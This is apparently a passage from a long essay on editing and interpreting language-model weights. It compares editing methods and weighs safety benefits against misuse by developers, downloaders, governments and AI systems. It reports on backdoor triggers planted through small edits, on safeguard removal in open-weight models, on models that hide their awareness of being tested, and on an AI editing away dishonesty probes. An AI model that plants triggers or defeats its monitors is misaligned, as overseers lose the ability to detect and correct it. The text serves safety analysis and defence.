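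Suppose that "Halden Shipping" and "of Halden Shipping" each have an entry, and that the model adds the two together. The method chooses the changes u₁ and u₂ to minimize

‖u₁ + u₂ − δ‖² + 0.04‖u₁‖² + 0.01‖u₂‖²

The solution is u₁ = 0.20δ and u₂ = 0.79δ. Most of the change goes to the longer phrase, which is rarer, so the edit disturbs less unrelated text. But a question containing "runs Halden Shipping" would get only a fifth of the change. The researchers therefore have the model reword each question in several ways before the edit, and solve at once for all the entries and all the edits in a batch.

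After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.5% and generalization was 97.0%, compared with 67.1% for the best rival. Locality fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its score on general tasks. These results are much better than those for ordinary networks, but the entries, like a ROME key, identify only the subject. An edit that changes Halden's chief executive could therefore also change its home port, and CounterFact's locality questions wouldn't reveal this.

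### The model, or a database beside it?

Kim's table model also combines a network with tables. The network has 103 million trained weights and reads 8 gigabytes of fixed tables, but facts added later go into neither. Writing new facts into the tables failed because the last few tokens before an answer are usually standard wording that many questions share.

The edit layer instead keeps a list of records. Each contains the subject's name, the answer and a key, which is the model's activation vector at the point where the answer should begin. A record takes effect only if the name appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the current activation vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the key. The layer then raises the score of the answer's first token to 1.5 above the highest score, and continues through the remaining tokens until the answer is complete.

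This is how the model kept its near-perfect scores through 10,000 edits. When the edits were made by fine-tuning instead, it recalled at most 36.3% of them and could barely predict ordinary text. A person can read, correct or delete any record.

The layer is a database with a well-designed trigger. It sets the model's answer without giving the network anything to reason with. If someone asks where the head of Halden was born, the record for "Tomas Lind" should stay inactive. If it activated, the model would give a name instead of a place.

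EngramEdit is closer to editing the model, because its vectors enter the residual stream and later layers compute with them. On MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts in sequence, it was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model wrote out its reasoning. When the model had to answer immediately, EngramEdit did only about as well as fine-tuning. So the edited facts seem to help mainly when the model writes down a name that triggers the next lookup. A database that the model consulted at every step could provide much the same benefit.

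The distinction matters for removing a fact, but hardly matters to someone who only wants the model to name the right chief executive. Deleting a record from Kim's edit layer brings back the answer the network would have given before the edit. Clearing table entries might not remove Anna Berg from Cheng and colleagues' model either, since it could still answer some factual questions with its memory switched off.

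### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly labeled concepts are present, then calculates its output from those estimates. The largest such language model appears to be Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, which has 8 billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) place its concept layer between the last transformer layer and the output matrix. To get the labels, they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model that labeled over a trillion tokens of text.

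Each concept has a strength c and a vector e. If w is the output matrix's vector for some token, the token's score is

c₁(e₁ · w) + c₂(e₂ · w) + c₃(e₃ · w) + … + an unlabeled part

Suppose the vector for an explosives concept adds 4 to the score for "detonator" at full strength. At strength 0.9, the concept adds 3.6, and setting its strength to zero removes exactly that amount. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) recommends this method for harmful answers. An engineer would trace such an answer to the concepts responsible and suppress them at run time. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) suggests that this kind of steering could replace thousands of safety training examples.

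The arithmetic is exact only for the last step. It doesn't explain why the transformer layers detected a concept, and the unlabeled part could still make "detonator" more likely. The concepts are also far too broad to hold the name of Halden's chief executive, so the design is better suited to habits and subjects than to facts.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside test of Steerling-8B and an ordinary Qwen model, concluded that interpretability methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

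### What editability costs

| Design | Largest test | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million weights | Like losing 5% of the training compute for general knowledge, and 38% for fields close to the deleted one |
| Removable modules | 5 billion weights | Small for the knowledge that stays |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same ability |
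| Engram | 40 billion weights in controlled tests | None; most scores improved |
| Kim's table model | 103 million trained weights | None in prediction, but 8 gigabytes of extra storage |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | Scores within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute |

The clearest evidence on whether these drawbacks shrink as models grow comes from removable modules. Roland and colleagues found that in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the loss on retained knowledge stayed small while the loss on removed knowledge grew, as a developer would want. For selective gradient masking, the leakage results are encouraging, but the researchers measured the harm to general knowledge at only one model size. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights. These experiments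 route what the model learns into small additions to an already trained, frozen network, so they don't show what drawbacks routing would have in a model of that size trained from scratch.

Sparse networks are at the other extreme. Larger ones offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the ability of the best models. Readability doesn't always require such a large sacrifice, since Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 kept its original size and training data.

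Steerling-8B's benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of its named-concept layer on performance, because the rival models, which lack the layer, also had more training. Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence by training smaller models with and without the layer. Over a thousandfold range of compute, the layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow. The models' representations also matched the labeled concepts more closely as compute increased. Guide Labs sells this approach and chose the measures, so an independent replication would be valuable.

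Developers have already adopted Engram, the one design that makes models better. At the same total size and computation per token, it raised a model's score on MMLU from 57.4% to 60.4%, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 50.9% to 55.9%. Keeping a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* devotes 196 billion weights to such tables, and Cai and colleagues list a recent Qwen model with a related design. Both developers seem to have wanted more capacity, and editing came later as a side benefit.

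Removable modules could also be worth building, but only for a developer who would otherwise train several models. A developer who wants a single model without virology can filter the training data instead. Named concepts are harder to justify to a company competing on benchmarks. They require labeling a trillion tokens and may make the model slightly weaker, and outside researchers have not yet managed to use the control they provide to correct mistakes.

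## Does editability make AI safer or more dangerous?

The edit that makes a model name Tomas Lind as head of Halden Shipping would work equally well with an impostor's name. Whether editability makes AI safer or more dangerous depends on who holds the weights and what they could do without editing. The natural comparison is with fine-tuning, because anyone who can edit a model's weights can usually fine-tune it too.

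### The developer

Developers often have to correct faults in models that were expensive to train. Fine-tuning costs much less, but its effects can spread far beyond the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after the training, and found features for "misaligned personas", as though the model had started to play a villain.

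An engineer who knows about such a feature could turn it down. Interpretability helped Wang and colleagues explain the misalignment, but they also repaired a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples, which requires no knowledge of the feature.

Direct editing might still save time and computing power, although Franzen notes that Takehi and colleagues have not yet established any savings. A clearer advantage is that an edit leaves a record others can check. ROME adds the product of two vectors to one matrix. A developer could publish those vectors, and an outsider with both versions of the model could confirm that nothing else had changed. The outsider might not be able to interpret the vectors, but would know exactly which matrix had changed. Fine-tuning typically changes so many weights that a list of them would be far less useful.

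The same tools let an owner secretly change a model's opinions. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a single edit was enough to bias a model. Owners can already bias a model with fine-tuning or hidden instructions. Editing would add the most to these methods if it could limit the change to one subject, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. Today's edits often affect related subjects too, which could make them easier to detect.

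### What an auditor can read

An auditor looks for behavior that the developer didn't intend or doesn't admit to. Shone and Dunlap based auditing methods on their comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning. These methods use a model's weights to find bad behavior that was deliberately trained into it.

Some of the test models had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In the best-known example, a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by a model with that preference. An auditor of the training data would see only numbers, but whatever the model learned must have changed its weights, so the weights are a particularly useful place to look.

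This kind of audit has two limitations. It requires the base model, which the developer has but an outside auditor may not. And a model trained on one narrow trait may be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding the average difference to the model's activations as a steering vector made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the training better than agents that could only question the model, even when the training had planted false facts. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Developers commonly mix their data, so audits of real models are probably harder than these tests suggest.

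Anthropic has used a weight change as an auditing tool. Researchers fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different behaviors, then trained a single LoRA adapter, a small addition to the weights, that makes all of them describe what they learned. The adapter also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways, and it achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. An auditor could attach it to a copy of a suspect model, ask questions and then delete the copy, so the adapter's side effects matter much less than in a model for public use.

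Other tools read activations directly and don't need the base model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

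Developers have started to depend on this kind of reading. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now concentrates on work that should be useful within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. For example, after Claude models attacked real computer systems, investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". This work is clearly valuable for safety, and none of it requires editing the model that the public uses.

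### Learning from a network instead of letting it act

In 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described microscope AI, an idea of Chris Olah's. People would train a network to predict something, study what it had learned and use that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the network act. A biologist might learn from a network how a disease develops, then design a treatment without the network's help. If training had given the network a harmful aim, it would have little opportunity to pursue it.

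Chess has provided a small test of this idea. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the network that seemed to go beyond human knowledge and selected board positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions as puzzles and then studied AlphaZero's solutions, after which all four did better on new puzzles.

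The grandmasters got no verbal explanation. Been Kim, one of the researchers, draws on an idea from teaching, that people learn best from problems slightly beyond their current ability. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it was hard to judge how complete it was.

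The experiment shows that people can learn from a network that plays better than they do. It is much weaker evidence that microscope AI can make AI safe. Only four players took part, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. For microscope AI to replace an acting system, people must be able to extract enough knowledge to manage without that system. The players learned only a few concepts, far less than they would need to play as well as AlphaZero.

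Chess may be an especially favorable case, too. Newsroom America points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists probably wouldn't be satisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science." He hopes other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. That could work, but people would then have to trust those tools.

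Commercial incentives also work against Microscope AI. A company that lets its model act will usually get results sooner than one that waits for people to learn what the model knows. Microscope AI is therefore more plausible as a way to do science than as a substitute for AI agents. It also involves only reading models, not editing them.

### Anyone with a downloaded copy

People who download an open-weight model can remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names advertise this removal, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Some of these users are safety researchers. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, so editing mainly makes removing them cheaper.

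An attacker can also edit a falsehood into a model and then share the model. But fine-tuning currently works better for this. When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on false claims, the models used and defended those claims, while their edited models mostly did not. An edit might still be enough for an attacker who only wants the model to answer one question wrongly.

Small edits can also plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that nobody had yet seen this in real use in mid-November 2026. Attackers could already plant triggers through training, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which several kinds of safety training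 failed to remove triggers planted this way. Editing adds to the danger because the change can be so small that the model's ordinary test scores may hardly change.

A model whose safeguards have been removed can also contain a planted trigger. People who choose such a model already know that its weights differ from the official ones, so finding differences between the two versions doesn't show whether somebody has also planted a trigger.

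### Finding an edit

Anyone with a trusted copy of the original model can detect an edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder case, where only the edited model is available.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of telling edited facts from unedited ones and showed that simple classifiers could do it using a model's activations or output probabilities. But the user had to know which facts to check, and the study left open how to tell whether a model contained any edits at all.

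Youssef and colleagues removed the need for a list of suspect facts. Their method learns to read the new answer from the edited matrix:

1. They made 600 known edits, mostly with ROME or a variant of it, and kept the edited matrix from each.
2. They gave the model a fixed, meaningless input of five invented tokens, with one of the edited matrices in place.
3. They trained the other weights in the same layer until the model responded to each matrix with the answer that the edit had inserted.

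After this training, the model could usually name the new answer from a matrix that was not in the training examples. If someone had edited a model to name an impostor as head of Halden, the method would output the impostor's name but not the question it answered. It remained at least 85% accurate on kinds of facts missing from the training examples. The researchers think it works mainly because ROME makes the new answer far too prominent. If so, the method depends on a flaw in ROME and would do worse against a more careful edit.

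They also tried to reverse edits without knowing what had changed. They split the edited matrix into simple pieces, much as parameter decomposition does, but with the pieces at right angles to one another and in order of strength:

W′ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A strong ROME edit should show up among the first pieces. For example, if the original matrix has two pieces, with strengths 3 and 2, and an edit adds a third with strength 10, deleting the strongest piece restores the original matrix exactly. But if the edit had a strength of only 2.5, deleting the strongest piece would remove original content and leave the edit in place.

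In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece was almost identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and deleting it restored the original answer in 87% of cases. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and deleting one piece restored 5% of the original answers. The table shows the results, in percent, of deleting the number of pieces that worked best for each model, between 11 and 15.

| Model | New answer identified from the weights | Original answer restored | New answer still given |
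|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Both methods did worse on the newer models. A defender also wouldn't know in advance how many pieces to delete, and deleting the strongest ones can remove knowledge unrelated to the edit. Reversing an edit therefore looks more useful for investigating a suspicious model than for making it fit to use.

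Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, had AI agents build a detector that looks for hidden triggers in a model's weights without a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the tampered test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the untampered ones. The result is promising, but false alarms would be a serious problem on a large model-sharing site. If 10 of 10,000 models had hidden triggers, the detector would find about nine of them and also flag about 970 harmless models. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real, so every flagged model would need a closer inspection.

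Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection. Sites that share models should scan them, compare each one with the base model its uploader declares, and display its origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. Users should prefer official releases, because popularity is not evidence of safety. They should also keep passwords and important systems out of an AI agent's reach and log what the agent does. These last two precautions work even if every detector fails, and they protect equally well against triggers planted by fine-tuning.

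### A government

A government can get hold of weights by training a model, downloading one or ordering a company to hand them over. It could also order the company to change the weights on its behalf. In each case it could already require fine-tuning, filters on the model's answers or instructions hidden from users.

Editing would make narrower demands practical. A court could order a developer to correct one false statement about Anna Berg without requiring a new model. But an order to erase her data would be hard to enforce today, because most unlearning seems to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and ordinary tests often don't detect the difference. Reading models could be useful to regulators sooner than editing them. A regulator with access to a model before and after its final training could use Shone and Dunlap's methods to look for behavior the developer hadn't disclosed.

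Censors could also exploit narrow edits. A government could make a model avoid one historical event, or describe one minister favorably, and leave everything else alone, so most users would have no reason to complain. These edits would also be harder to detect, because the usual defense against tampering is to compare a model with the official copy, which does not help if the government ordered the change to the official copy.

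### An AI system

An AI system might also be able to change its own weights or another model's. Goedecke says the work by Takehi and colleagues attracted so much attention because of the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI becomes better than people at improving language models and each improved model helps to make the next. Goedecke thinks the experiments fall well short of this, because a good human researcher could have done the same work.

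Direct editing by an AI system should also be compared with fine-tuning. A system with write access to weights and enough computing power could train a model instead, and Syed's repair of Qwen by gradient descent took only minutes. Direct editing needs no training run, so it might leave less for people to notice. In the self-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues, the largest model improved itself only modestly and often withdrew its edits, so for now direct editing adds little to what a system could do by fine-tuning.

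More worryingly, a system could edit away the signals that people use to monitor it. A probe for dishonesty, for example, relies on a particular direction in the activations. Training against probes can already make them unreliable, and a system that could see and rewrite its own weights could do so more directly. Developers can prevent much of this, without solving interpretability, by not letting an AI system write to the weights it runs on. Zeng and colleagues argue that weights should be treated like code, audited before release and monitored for later changes, partly because an employee could tamper with them too.

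### Does understanding speed up capabilities?

Everything above assumes that AI's general ability stays the same, but a developer who understands a model better can probably also make it more capable. Franzen reports that Maxime Fournes, chief executive of Pause AI, responded to the MIT experiments by objecting that successful weight editing could accelerate dangerous progress. Pause AI wants frontier AI development to stop until it is proven safe and under democratic control.

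The argument applies even if no one misuses the research. Developers use interpretability to find what limits a model, fix it, and build more capable models before anyone has learned to control them. Safety researchers who publish their tools would then be helping to bring about the situation they fear.

The Qwen repair is only weak evidence for Fournes's view, because it removed an obstacle without adding a new ability. But the next step taken by ZhiW's group does support it. After recognizing that the edit was a form of steering, the group trained an additional vector to control its strength, which made the edit more effective. Better understanding had led directly to a more capable model, though on a small scale.

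The usual reply is that developers will keep making models more capable anyway, and that without interpretability they will do it blindly. Goodfire describes present methods as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, hoping their tests will catch everything the model learned that they didn't intend. The company compares this to selective breeding, and its own approach to genetic engineering. Emergent misalignment is an example of what can go wrong, because few people would have guessed that training a model on bad code could make it malicious in general.

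The reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of what Fournes claims. Goodfire also expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from its methods, which means more capable models for the same computing power. Because Goodfire sells a way to build better models, it can't also argue that its work has no effect on how fast they improve.

The disagreement is therefore about whether interpretability improves control more than it speeds up progress. So far it probably does. Developers have made models far more capable with larger training runs and better data, while understanding very little of what happens inside them, so interpretability would have to contribute a great deal to change the pace. Oversight has fewer alternatives. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so if people can't read a model's internal state, they have little else to monitor.

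### Who gains more, now and if editing became exact?

With edits as imprecise as they are today, developers can improve safety more by reading a model's weights and activations than by changing them, while attackers gain more from changing them. A developer needs an edit to hold however a question is worded, leave other knowledge intact and survive later edits, and editing methods for ordinary networks rarely achieve all three. Removing a fact is even harder, because a model usually recalls it through many neurons. An attacker may need only one unnoticed change, and may not care if it damages some obscure knowledge.

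Even so, the overall effect currently seems to favor safety. Attackers can already do most of what they want by fine-tuning, so editing lets them do it with fewer resources and sometimes less visibly. Interpretability gives auditors information they couldn't get by fine-tuning a model or asking it questions. The advantage is modest, since most auditing results come from models with faults that researchers planted.

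Exact editing would change this, because it would give each holder of the weights something that fine-tuning can't provide:

| Holder of the weights | Main benefit of exact editing | Main danger of exact editing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Could remove dangerous knowledge before release | Could change one opinion with no visible side effects |
| Person with a downloaded copy | Could correct errors without the developer's help | Could plant a falsehood that detectors miss |
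| Government | Could order a specific correction and check the result | Could censor one subject in the official copy |
| AI system | Could repair faults as they appear | Could add abilities or defeat monitoring |

Developers would gain the most compared with what exists now. Safeguards on open-weight models are weak because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, where users can get at it. If developers could remove it completely, users would have to teach it to the model again, which requires the right documents and more skill. But an editing tool precise enough to remove knowledge could probably also insert it, and perhaps abilities too. Fournes's objection would then be much stronger, because developers could improve models without waiting for a training run.

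Edits would also become harder to detect. The method by Youssef and colleagues works because current edits make the new answer too prominent, which an exact edit need not do. Comparing a model with a trusted original would still reveal every changed weight, so keeping original copies secure would matter much more than it does today. This would protect people from strangers who tamper with a shared model, but not from the company or government that makes the original, because if it edited a belief before release, outsiders would have no earlier version for comparison.
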